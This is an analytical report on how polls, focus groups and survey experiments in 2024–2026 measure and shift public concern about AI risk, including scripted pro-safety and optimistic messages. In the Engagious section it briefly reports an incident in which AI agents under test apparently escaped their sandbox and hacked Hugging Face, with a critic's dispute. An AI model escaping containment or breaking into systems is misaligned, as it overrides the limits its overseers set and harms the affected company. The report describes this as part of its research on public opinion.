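In focus groups, people talk about jobs, bills, false information and loneliness, and bring up human extinction in passing, if at all. Extinction looks like a bigger concern in the Politico poll, partly because the pollster supplies the scenario. It is easy to agree that there is a moderate risk of something the interviewer has just described. The question also sets no date, so someone who thinks AI might destroy humanity in 200 years can truthfully answer "moderate" even if they would tell a focus group moderator that it isn't a worry yet.

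People can also believe in a danger without giving it much thought. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota whose main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up "Terminator", in which robots try to kill everyone, and did not dismiss the idea. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", he said. A pollster might well count Theusch as worried about catastrophe, while someone listening to him in a group would hear that he was mainly worried about his job.

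Annenberg's data are evidence that poll answers about AI in general are not pseudo-opinions. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both early and mid-2026. Their answers about whether AI would be good or bad for the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two waves, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 no relation. Their reports of how often they used AI, a matter of fact, had a correlation of 0.66. Their opinions were thus about as consistent as their accounts of their own behaviour. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, though, and answers on such an unfamiliar subject may well be less stable.

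Polls that ask about priorities give much the same picture as the focus groups. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or exactly a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two. In the Ipsos poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent a high risk of many lost jobs, compared with 33 per cent who saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey from the spring in which harm from AI to the political process was Americans' third-greatest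 fear and harm from AI to the economy their seventh.

The results differ mostly between questions about belief and questions about priority, and only a little between polls and focus groups. Polls are the better guide to how much of the public accepts a claim about extinction, provided the reader looks at the strong answers separately. Open answers and group discussions show what people bring up unprompted, but that depends on who takes part. In the summer wave of Annenberg's survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. A group of enthusiasts, like the Georgians who used ChatGPT every week, may therefore start out less worried.

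The choice of baseline question also determines how many people could shift. Of eight Americans picked at random in mid-September 2026, about five would already have seen at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, so the case for worry could have converted only the other three on that question. If they had been asked whether AI was one of their two most important issues, seven or eight could still have changed their answer to yes.

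## What happened when focus groups heard scripted cases for and against AI safety rules?

Engagious, the firm that runs the Swing Voter Project, conducted the closest published match to a focus group that hears both sides on AI risk. On 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026, it ran dial tests with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It tested a script in favour of AI safety rules and an opposing "techno-optimistic" script. Engagious published the main findings in a two-page topline summary.

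### The case for the rules

Engagious planned to begin with what people already disliked about AI, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to what the government should do. By the second round, the pro-safety script had four parts, in this order:

1. Present harms: lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: a recent incident in which AI agents hacked a company called Hugging Face.
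3. Future catastrophes: people using AI to cause mass harm, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. Six rules, which the script justified by saying that the leading AI companies were not taking safety seriously.

Under the rules, the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks. AI companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch" to turn off an AI in a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

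Participants in the first round supported all six rules whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The variety of the rules helps explain this. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is absurd may still want a say over a nearby data centre, or want to keep advanced chips away from China.

Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. They distrusted bureaucracy and were more receptive to the specific rules than to the idea of "more regulation". They also worried more than liberals that China or another country would get hold of chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men objected that nothing would make China restrain itself if America did, though most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the specific rules too, but some, including a woman who asked "Who's regulating the regulators?", expected companies to flout them or the government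 to enforce them badly.

The script may not have created much of this support. Two months earlier, the firm's president, Rich Thau, had moderated two groups of North Carolina voters who had switched from Biden to Trump. NPR reported that these voters were split over whether they still supported Trump but broadly agreed about AI. Steve M., who worried about lost jobs and about students who no longer think for themselves, would have preferred to shut AI down. He thought that was unlikely, so he wanted world leaders to regulate it together, and many of the others agreed. Thau thought they were turning to political leaders because they felt they could do little themselves. If the conservatives in July already held similar views, they only needed to hear rules they could accept. Engagious gives no answers from before the scripts, so there is no way to tell how much support the session added.

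### From three famous names to a hack

In the first round, Engagious relied on endorsements to make catastrophe plausible. It scripted an argument that participants should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build advanced AI, had warned of the danger. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The full extent of the incident became public while Engagious was rewriting its scripts, and the firm replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants in the second round had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the new passage had a "sizable persuasive effect", and people stopped dismissing the future dangers as fearmongering.

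Engagious had not expected to need a real example of harm, but concluded that the example explained the difference in results between the rounds. However, it had changed at least three passages between the rounds, so other changes may have contributed.

| Passage | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to believe in catastrophe | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
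| Effect of AI on people | "AI is making people dumber" | "AI is dehumanizing" |
| Science fiction | No explicit acknowledgement reported | Script admits that the risk sounds like Hollywood |

The claim that AI was making people dumber failed because participants who used AI did not think this was true of themselves, although many worried about its effect on children. Its replacement scored much better, especially with liberals. Listeners may be more receptive to the rest of a script, including the part about catastrophe, if fewer passages annoy them.

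The script's admission about science fiction may also have helped. Participants in the second round brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious thinks the script may have prompted this by giving them a familiar reference point. People who would be embarrassed to take a film plot seriously may find it easier after hearing the comparison in the script.

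Even in the central swap, Engagious changed two things at once by removing the names of three well-known men and adding an event. In the Slingshot survey, several people distrusted Musk's warning because he was building the technology he warned about. If conservatives in the first round reacted the same way, removing the names might have improved the script regardless of what replaced them.

The firm showed the old script in July and the new one in August, probably to different people, rather than randomly assigning participants to a script as an experiment would. The August participants had seen another two weeks of news about AI, and some of them may have arrived more worried than the July participants.

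Engagious also gives no sample size, dial scores or before-and-after figures, so readers can't tell how large a "sizable" effect was. Suppose each round had 32 participants and the number who found catastrophe plausible rose from 16 to 24. A standard test that treats participants' responses as independent gives a p-value of about 0.04. Applying the design effect of 1.7 from the earlier example, which allows for people in the same group responding alike, raises the p-value to about 0.11. An increase from half the participants to three-quarters could therefore be due to chance, even though it would look dramatic to anyone watching the sessions.

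Engagious reports that future dangers no longer seemed implausible. It does not claim that support for the rules rose between the rounds, and its July finding is a reason to doubt that it did, because people who already backed the rules without fearing a catastrophe had little room to back them more. The incident may therefore have made people take catastrophe seriously without winning additional support for regulation. It might have strengthened existing support or made AI a higher priority for people, but the topline has no evidence on either.

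Others have described the incident differently. *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) describes an essay in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the hack as the rise and fall of three "civilizations" of AI agents. His critics found this too fanciful. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh argues that no rogue AI escaped and blames a chain of poor human decisions. Both pieces appeared after the August sessions. A participant who heard Dinesh's version might have wanted better engineering and stricter testing without becoming more afraid of AI acting by itself. Engagious mentions no rebuttal of its account in the opposing script, so its participants were probably reacting to a frightening story that most of them had never heard before and that nobody disputed.

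Despite these gaps, the sessions are useful as a source of ideas to test, which is how Merton thought focus groups should be used. They suggest that opening with warnings from AI executives works poorly with American conservatives, and that opening with a recent event may work better. A few participants are also enough to establish that some conservatives who dislike regulation in general will accept a list of specific rules.

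### Was the opposing script a fair opponent?

In the techno-optimistic script, participants heard that AI would bring exponential improvements in health and longevity, food production and the economy. They also heard that it would solve the problem of its own energy consumption and be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. They did not believe many of these claims, and Engagious calls the arguments weak.

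Any optimistic script would have faced an audience already wary of AI. In the Institute for Family Studies' *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, 36 per cent of American voters chose "a big threat" as the closest of four descriptions to their view of AI, while 35 per cent chose "concerning", 21 per cent "intriguing" and only 8 per cent "exciting". Participants who heard the pro-safety script first would have been even warier, but Engagious does not report which script came first.

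But the script also seems to have been a poor test of the case against the rules, because all the arguments that Engagious lists are about the benefits of AI. A person can believe every one of them and still want the Department of Energy to test AI systems. An opponent of the rules would more likely have said that they would slow American companies down while China carried on, that only large companies could cope with the paperwork, or that existing law already covers most of the harms. The conservative men had to raise the objection about China themselves. The script, as Engagious describes it, also left out the most common reason people gave Rethink Priorities for rejecting the extinction statement, that other problems matter more.

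Engagious does not say who paid for the sessions. In its topline, it calls the optimistic script the "opposition" and writes "we argued" about the pro-safety one, so the client probably wanted to promote safety rules. Such work would be normal for the firm, which explains in *We solve messaging challenges* that it watches people react to a client's message and uses their responses to "fine-tune those words and phrases". Elsewhere on its website, Engagious promises clients that they will know their message works, and quotes a satisfied executive from APCIA, an insurance trade association.

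A client with this aim benefits from replacing every ineffective passage at once and doesn't need to know which replacement worked. The client also has little reason to improve the other side's script. Engagious reports three changes to the pro-safety script and none to the optimistic one. By August, participants were comparing a revised pro-safety script with an optimistic script that may not have been revised.

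AI companies probably test their messages in private, but none appears to have published a focus group that heard both sides. The closest published test of the optimistic case is a survey experiment in *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) by Teneo, which advises companies on communications. Early in 2026, Teneo surveyed 2,004 adults in the United Kingdom to find out which arguments for AI persuade people. A randomly chosen sixth read nothing, and the others each read one of five messages of about 150 words. All then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the country.

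| Message | Support for increasing use of AI |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45% |
| AI can be safe and responsible | 45% |
| AI can make us all better off | 46% |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 48% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% |

Only the message about public services produced a statistically significant increase. When Teneo asked people why they liked it, most talked about the National Health Service, mentioning shorter waiting times most often, followed closely by less paperwork for staff. These promises are modest compared with the exponential gains in longevity that Engagious tested. An optimistic script about seeing a doctor sooner might well have done better with American participants too, although their health system is very different.

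Teneo's claim that only one argument changed minds is too strong. With 325 people in the control group and about 335 reading each message, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the 11-point increase runs from 3 to 19 points. The four-point gap between the messages about public services and about everyday life could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that at least one short argument in favour of AI can raise support for it immediately after people read it.

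The safety message promised clear rules, thorough testing and human accountability. Of the people who read it, 63 per cent found it believable and 60 per cent found it relevant, which put it at or near the top of the five messages on both measures. Yet support for AI was exactly the same among its readers as in the control group. Of the five results, this is the most useful for interpreting dial tests, because a passage that Engagious says "scored much better" may also be one that people enjoyed agreeing with but weren't persuaded by.

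### Five messages in Britain

Diffusion.Au, which has also studied attitudes to AI in the United States, worked with CPS Insights on a larger UK study that combined a dial test with focus groups. *UK Compass* draws on a late 2025 survey, with an effective sample of 2,774 adults after weighting, and on 48 participants in five online focus groups held in April 2026.

Daniel Stone, who runs Diffusion, wrote the report and moderated the groups. In *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) writes that philanthropy paid for the work and that no funder influenced what he examined or found. According to *UK AI Compass*, Diffusion's page introducing the report, the Minderoo Foundation was a partner in the survey. Stone also advises politicians and campaigners on how to win support for regulation, so he had much the same interest as Engagious in finding a message that works.

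Survey respondents listened to five recorded messages in random order and used a slider, scaled from 0 to 100, to show how persuasive they found each moment. Afterwards they gave each message a considered rating. Four messages called for protections: an independent regulator that could switch off unsafe systems, payment for creators whose work trains AI, a say for workers, and safeguards against "runaway risks". The fifth, on innovation and growth, called for an agile approach with clear rules based on risk. Because this message also accepted regulation, respondents never heard a full case against regulation.

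The messages on runaway risks and on innovation come closest to the two sides in the Engagious sessions. Ten seconds in, the average slider rating was 53.9 for runaway risks and 62.5 for innovation, the lowest and highest of the five messages. By the end, the gap had narrowed to 66.1 against 68.7. But innovation came last in the considered ratings, at 67.1, behind runaway risks, workers (72.2), the regulator (72.7) and copyright (75.4). The change between the slider and considered ratings was greatest among a group that Diffusion calls Alarmed Populists, about a fifth of the public, who are very worried about AI and have almost no trust in the government. They gave runaway risks a considered rating of 77 and innovation 61.

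Stone concludes that the strongest predictor of a message's success is whether it names who is responsible, describes a concrete harm and offers a clear remedy. Five messages are too few to establish that, because they also differed in subject, wording and familiarity. He also interprets low slider ratings in two ways. When ratings fell below 50 during a passage about corporations replacing British workers, he took this as disapproval of the corporations and a sign that the passage was working, but he took low ratings for runaway risks as a lack of concern. Either interpretation may be correct, but the ratings can't be used to tell which.

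The results on specific rules agree better with those from Engagious. When the message about the regulator reached its proposal, ratings rose by 11 to 18 points within 12 seconds in all six groups into which Diffusion divides the public, and the groups' ratings moved closer together. Britons shared the liberal Americans' doubts about enforcement. Eighty-five per cent wanted stronger laws on AI, but 80 per cent distrusted the government's ability to control it. Margaret, a retiree in one of the focus groups, thought the government could not regulate anything by itself and should give experts the power to act.

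Diffusion did randomise one comparison, asking about regulation in neutral wording, with a reference to dependence on American technology, or with a reference to competition from China. Mentioning American technology increased support by 10 points, and mentioning China increased it by 2. The conservative men's worry about China may therefore be a poor guide to what persuades people in other countries.

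The focus groups also revealed an objection to the message about workers that its ratings had hidden. In one group of nine, five people independently rejected its opening, a nostalgic appeal to British workers, even though the message scored above 70 on considered reflection and most participants agreed with its substance. Farah, who works on digital inclusion for a council in Birmingham, said the message was "written about us" and not for them. Flora, an employment lawyer, suggested keeping the argument but opening with a list of people who work in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms. If Engagious' participants had similar objections to particular phrases, a topline would be too short to include most of those objections.

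Stone asked all five groups to name a person they trusted on AI, and nobody could. Karim, a scientist in the health service, said there was no equivalent of Brian Cox, the physicist and television presenter. A British version of Engagious' first script would therefore have had trouble finding anyone to feature. Musk was the most divisive figure in the survey: 44 per cent of supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK viewed him favourably, compared with 3 per cent of Green supporters.

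Participants in the British groups reacted badly to talk of losing control of AI, as American conservatives had in July. Kirstie, a parent from the East Midlands, called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the fuss about computers before the year 2000. Freya said that people could simply pull the plug. Both were in the same session, so one may have encouraged the other. Their views may also not be typical, because most people in the survey sided with regulation when Diffusion set an argument for it based on an AI "takeover" against an argument for innovation.

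Stone advises attaching distant risks to something people can already see, such as a data centre near their town or a tool their doctor might use. Four months after his focus groups, Engagious did something similar by presenting the hack instead of the executives' warnings. Its participants were horrified, which fits his advice, but neither Stone nor Engagious randomly assigned people to hear the same warning with or without a present-day example.

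## How far does one argument move opinion, and what does a counterargument undo?

Engagious changed several passages at once, so its sessions can't show how much any one argument moved opinion. Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried to measure this in 2024 with four small polls of the American public. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published them on its blog. About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the main poll.

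Respondents first gave their p(doom), defined in the question as the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or leave it "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Finally, they gave their p(doom) again.

Ten of the arguments were about danger. AI Impacts has published them as a list that reduces each argument to a few steps and gives one to three counterarguments. The "second species" argument, for example, says that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better. It concludes that AI will dominate humans because it will in effect be a species that does both better still. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

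### With and without the other side

In the first poll, people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their p(doom), which confused Grace and Young. They came to suspect that the cause was the counterarguments they had printed beneath each argument. When they left these out of the second and fourth polls, p(doom) went up overall.

| | With counterarguments (40 people) | Without (main poll, 500 people) |
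|---|---|---|
| Raised their p(doom) | 7 people (17.5%) | 20% |
| Lowered it | 21 people (52.5%) | 15% |
| Gave the same answer | 12 people (30%) | 65% |
| Net shift towards worry | −35 points | +5 points |
| Gross shift | 70% | 35% |

In the main poll, the ten real arguments raised the average p(doom) by about 1.3 percentage points. The average starting answer across the polls was 24 per cent, so a typical argument moved opinion very little.

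The coin-tossing test from the earlier example gives a p-value of about 0.013 for a split of 21 to 7, so the fall is unlikely to be luck. In the main poll, about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. The evidence that p(doom) fell among the 40 people who saw counterarguments is stronger than the evidence that it rose among the 500 in the main poll. But Grace and Young compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning people within one poll to see the counterarguments or not, so other differences between the polls could have contributed.

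### The music argument and the slider

The eleventh argument was a control. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It was the third worst at raising p(doom), ahead of two of the arguments about danger.

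Some respondents may have taken the argument as a claim about music and rated that claim convincing. Whatever the reason, the ratings are a poor guide to persuasion, as they were in Teneo's British experiment. Every argument averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. One person gave an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their p(doom) from 26 per cent to 0.

The control also raises doubts about the 1.3 points. Some people give a different number the second time whatever they read in between, so an argument's effect is its shift minus the shift among people who read about music. Grace does not report the average shift for the music argument, but writes that it "looked a lot like other arguments" overall.

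Some people typed their answer as a number, some moved a slider and others chose a range, such as 5–25 per cent. Slider users changed their answers far more often, in both directions. Grace thinks this is because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. If so, much of the gross shift among slider users came from imprecise input rather than changed opinions.

Buttons produced much lower starting answers. Young suspected that seeing buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer feel more acceptable. The buttons also distorted the size of each change. To calculate the average, the researchers treated each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range (the square root of the two ends multiplied together), so the 5–25 per cent button counts as about 11 per cent and the 1–5 per cent button as about 2. A rise from 4 to 6 per cent therefore counts as nine points, and a rise from 6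 to 24 per cent counts as no change.

The arguments that raised p(doom) most were about ordinary human activity getting out of hand:

- **Human non-alignment:** AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would consider catastrophic.
- **Catastrophic tools:** AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands.
- **Speed:** events may move too fast for people to make meaningful choices about them.

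Arguments about AI as a new and hostile agent, including the second species argument, came next. Arguments about competition between developers, the size of AI's effects and the difficulty of understanding how AI systems work did worse, and the argument from expert opinion came last.

This ranking is weak evidence. If the 500 people were spread evenly, about 45 read each argument, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for one argument's net shift would extend about 17 points either way, while the net shift for the whole poll was 5. Grace herself calls the work a "small and scrappy poll" done without careful analysis or error checking. The ranking is still useful to anyone writing scripts for a focus group, because it suggests that the arguments about human misuse deserve a proper test.

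### Asking people whether they changed their minds

A pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, produced a much more encouraging result for campaigners. He had 100 Americans each read one of four texts on catastrophic risk, which took about three minutes. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and 21 per cent said they were "much more concerned".

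One text compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell an honest candidate from a flatterer or a schemer, and people training a superintelligent AI might have the same trouble. Of those who read this text, 52 per cent (probably 13 out of 25) said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks.

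Wilson had no control group, and he did not ask how concerned people were before they read the texts. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and relatives, whom he thanks for listening to him talk about AI risk for months. He concludes that such texts can definitely shift concern, citing an effect size, Cohen's f, of 0.228. But that statistic measures how much the average results for the four texts differed from one another, so it would be zero if all four had worked equally well. The differences also weren't statistically significant.

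The wording of the question is a more general problem. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, showed that people asked whether something changed their opinion often state their opinion instead. In 2017, a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a Republican Senate candidate, and 29% said "more likely". Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway.

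They tested the idea with Tony Cornish, a lesser-known Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of making inappropriate sexual comments. Asked directly, 87 per cent of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him. The researchers also ran an experiment in which only a randomly chosen group read about the accusation. Democrats who read about it supported Cornish as much as those who did not, presumably because few would have voted for him anyway. Among Republicans, the accusation lowered support by two points on a seven-point scale.

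Asking people directly about changes in their opinion got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 such comparisons. When people could state their opinion first, the share who reported any change fell by 10 percentage points.

When nobody measured opinion beforehand, Graham and Coppock recommend instead asking people what they think now, then what they would have thought had they not known the information. This method got the direction of the change wrong in only 3 of the 20 comparisons. The survey company SurveyMonkey tried it after a new variant of COVID-19 appeared. When asked directly, 39 per cent of people said they had become more concerned about the disease and 16 per cent said less. With the paired questions, the figures were 17 and 8 per cent.

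In Wilson's survey, someone who had worried about AI for years could easily have ticked "more concerned" just to express that worry. This may explain much of the gap between his 79 per cent and the 20 per cent who raised their p(doom) in the main AI Impacts poll. The rest of the gap may reflect a real difference, since his texts were longer and he asked about concern instead of probability. A focus group moderator who ends by asking "Did that change anyone's mind?" will have the same problem. The statistician Thomas Lumley (2022) thinks that asking the same question again is a much better way to detect change, although it can mean keeping a question after thinking of a better one.

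Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 AI researchers and professionals, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a randomly assigned passage. Three of the passages were warnings about technology by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who describes dramatic AI progress in the near future. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a magazine article about preventing the malicious use of AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

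Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated fell slightly, and agreement that researchers should be concerned about them rose slightly, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Readers of the baseline article responded much like the others. Some participants had specific objections. One complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and said that anyone who could predict the future that way would be rich from the stock market.

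Field thinks the experts hold coherent worldviews that a short text cannot easily change. He may well be right, but his experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. He also found that experts who knew less about AI safety were less concerned, and suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of their scepticism. It is just as plausible that their lack of concern explains the unfamiliarity, because people who are not worried about a danger have little reason to read about it.

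### Do opposing arguments cancel out?

Political scientists have run larger experiments on competing messages, though on other subjects. In a 2004 chapter, "The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing", Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that most earlier experiments had given people only one side. They asked Americans about government spending on the poor and whether to let an extremist group hold a rally. People who heard only one side, such as the case for free speech or the case for public safety, tended to move towards it. Those who heard both mostly took the position that fitted their existing values, so the opposing messages largely cancelled out.

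In "Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies" (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman also tested how much the strength of an argument matters. They had one group of people rate arguments about a limit on urban growth and about a hate group's rally, then showed different combinations of those arguments to other people. Equally strong arguments on opposite sides roughly offset each other. When a strong argument met a weak one, opinion moved towards the strong one, even if people had seen the weak one more often. A weak argument could also push better-informed people towards the other side.

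In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), which draws on many survey experiments, Alexander Coppock found that people with very different politics tend to move in the direction of the information they receive, by small and fairly similar amounts. He saw little sign that evidence strengthens opponents' existing views. These findings are averages, so they are compatible with the 15 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents who lowered their p(doom) after reading an argument for worry. Many of them may simply have failed to give the same answer twice.

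People who saw both the arguments and the counterarguments about AI moved down three times as often as up, so the two did not cancel out. The arguments alone produced a net shift of +5 points, and the two together produced −35. If the effects simply add up, the counterarguments account for −40. With only 40 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate runs from about −16 to −64, but even −16 is about three times the size of the arguments' effect.

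One possible reason is that the counterarguments were stronger. "Elephants have not dominated beetles" is more vivid than a chain of abstract premises, and Chong and Druckman's results suggest that the stronger side should win. Testing this would require a separate measure of strength, and rating how compelling an argument is may not be enough, given what happened with the music argument.

The counterarguments also came last, so they were freshest in people's minds when they answered again. A third possible explanation, suggested in a reader's comment on the AI Impacts post, is that people state a higher p(doom) than they believe. The commenter doubts that the median person really expects a one in nine chance of extinction. If respondents started with a careless, high number, any reason for doubt could have prompted them to correct it. The fall would then reflect the first answer more than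 the quality of the counterarguments.

Another reader proposed following each counterargument with a reply, which might restore the original effect or just reverse the direction again. Grace and Young's polls did not test this, but the three explanations predict different results. If people are swayed most by the argument they read last, a reply should raise p(doom) again. If they had only corrected a careless answer, they would have no reason to return to it. If they respond to the strength of an argument, the result depends on how good the reply is.

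A proper test would randomly assign people to read the argument alone, the argument and counterargument in either order, or the argument, counterargument and reply, with a control group that read about something else. If people changed their answers as often as in the main poll, detecting a 5-point difference in net shift between two versions would take about 2,200 people per version. A focus group could at least show whether participants repeat the counterargument in their own words, and whether they think the reply answers it.

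### Policies with an objection attached

The AI Policy Institute, an American group that polls on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes most of the questions as pairing each policy option with its strongest objection. The full wording is in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Eight questions each described a proposal, gave a reason from its supporters and then one or more objections from its critics, and asked whether people supported it.

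| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests required by law before release | 71% | 13% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers | 70% | 14% |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 69% | 14% |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 64% | 16% |
| Permanent legal status for the federal AI testing office | 64% | 17% |
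| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% |

All eight proposals had majority support even though the critics' objections came last. This is some evidence that a brief objection placed last does not always outweigh the case before it. It can't show how much support the objections removed, because the institute never asked about the same proposal without them. Agreement was higher, at 82 to 86 per cent, for three statements presented without an objection: that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But these are easier to agree with than a new review process, and one of them opens with the claim that the risk is serious.

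The longest objection was to shared international standards, and it included the same warning about China that some conservative men raised in the Engagious groups. Only 49 per cent of Republicans supported the standards, while 33 per cent opposed them. The objection may have lowered their support, or Republicans may just dislike international agreements.

Some of the questions fall short of presenting the "strongest objection". In the institute's best-known result, voters preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation by 78 to 8 per cent. The description of the safeguards mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control. Under the other option, users would be responsible for illegal activity and developers would face no additional rules, but the question gave no reason to prefer this. In a question that did mention red tape and slower innovation, respondents preferred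 a formal safety review to light-touch oversight by 68 to 20 per cent.

The options offered could matter more than any objection. Asked to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, 57 per cent of voters chose the ban. The share was 38 per cent when the alternative was to allow them with safeguards on the AI systems, though neither question gave an argument against the ban.

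## Do warnings of catastrophe move people more than present harms?

Anyone writing an argument for worrying about AI has to decide how much to say about harms that people can already see, such as lost jobs and deepfakes, and how much to say about human extinction. Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and that this suits technology companies. Some campaigners who fear extinction say that the subject doesn't move most people.

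### Headlines about the end of humanity

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific in the first half of 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

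Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the quality of the writing would be similar across groups.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines.

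| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
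| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the 69 were true, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

The catastrophe headlines twice raised the capability rating for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, which is a small effect. Hoes and Gilardi describe it as greater concern, but it is a change in belief, because participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that the question mixed up several things, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

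The distraction theory predicts negative effects in the rows about present harms, and only one is negative. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly misses significance after adjustment. The third experiment was larger and found no such fall. Its p-value before adjustment was 0.45, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as big as the earlier one is unlikely. The second experiment included Britons and had each person rate only one statement of each kind, and either difference might explain the fall. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right.

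*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the finding "rather definitive" and claims that reading about catastrophe clearly increases concern about present harms too. The first experiment supports that claim, but the third gives it little support after adjustment. The post also objects to the conclusion that people are more concerned about present harms, and this objection is stronger. Participants rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms but similar in impact, and a person can reasonably worry a lot about something unlikely.

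The same post quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, admitting that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out. He separates distraction in public opinion from distraction among the advocacy groups that compete to influence policy. He thinks neither has happened, but an experiment with headlines can test only for distraction in public opinion.

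### What a score of 14 out of 100 measures

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, sought funding on Manifund to test what moves people to act on AI risk. In the proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its director described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who say they are concerned about AI and the few who join a campaign. The organisation planned to randomly assign people to read about different harms, in eight conditions, and then see whether they would sign a petition or join a group.

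The resulting trial, published in March 2026, was preregistered and had 3,467 British participants. Researchers combined the answers into an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

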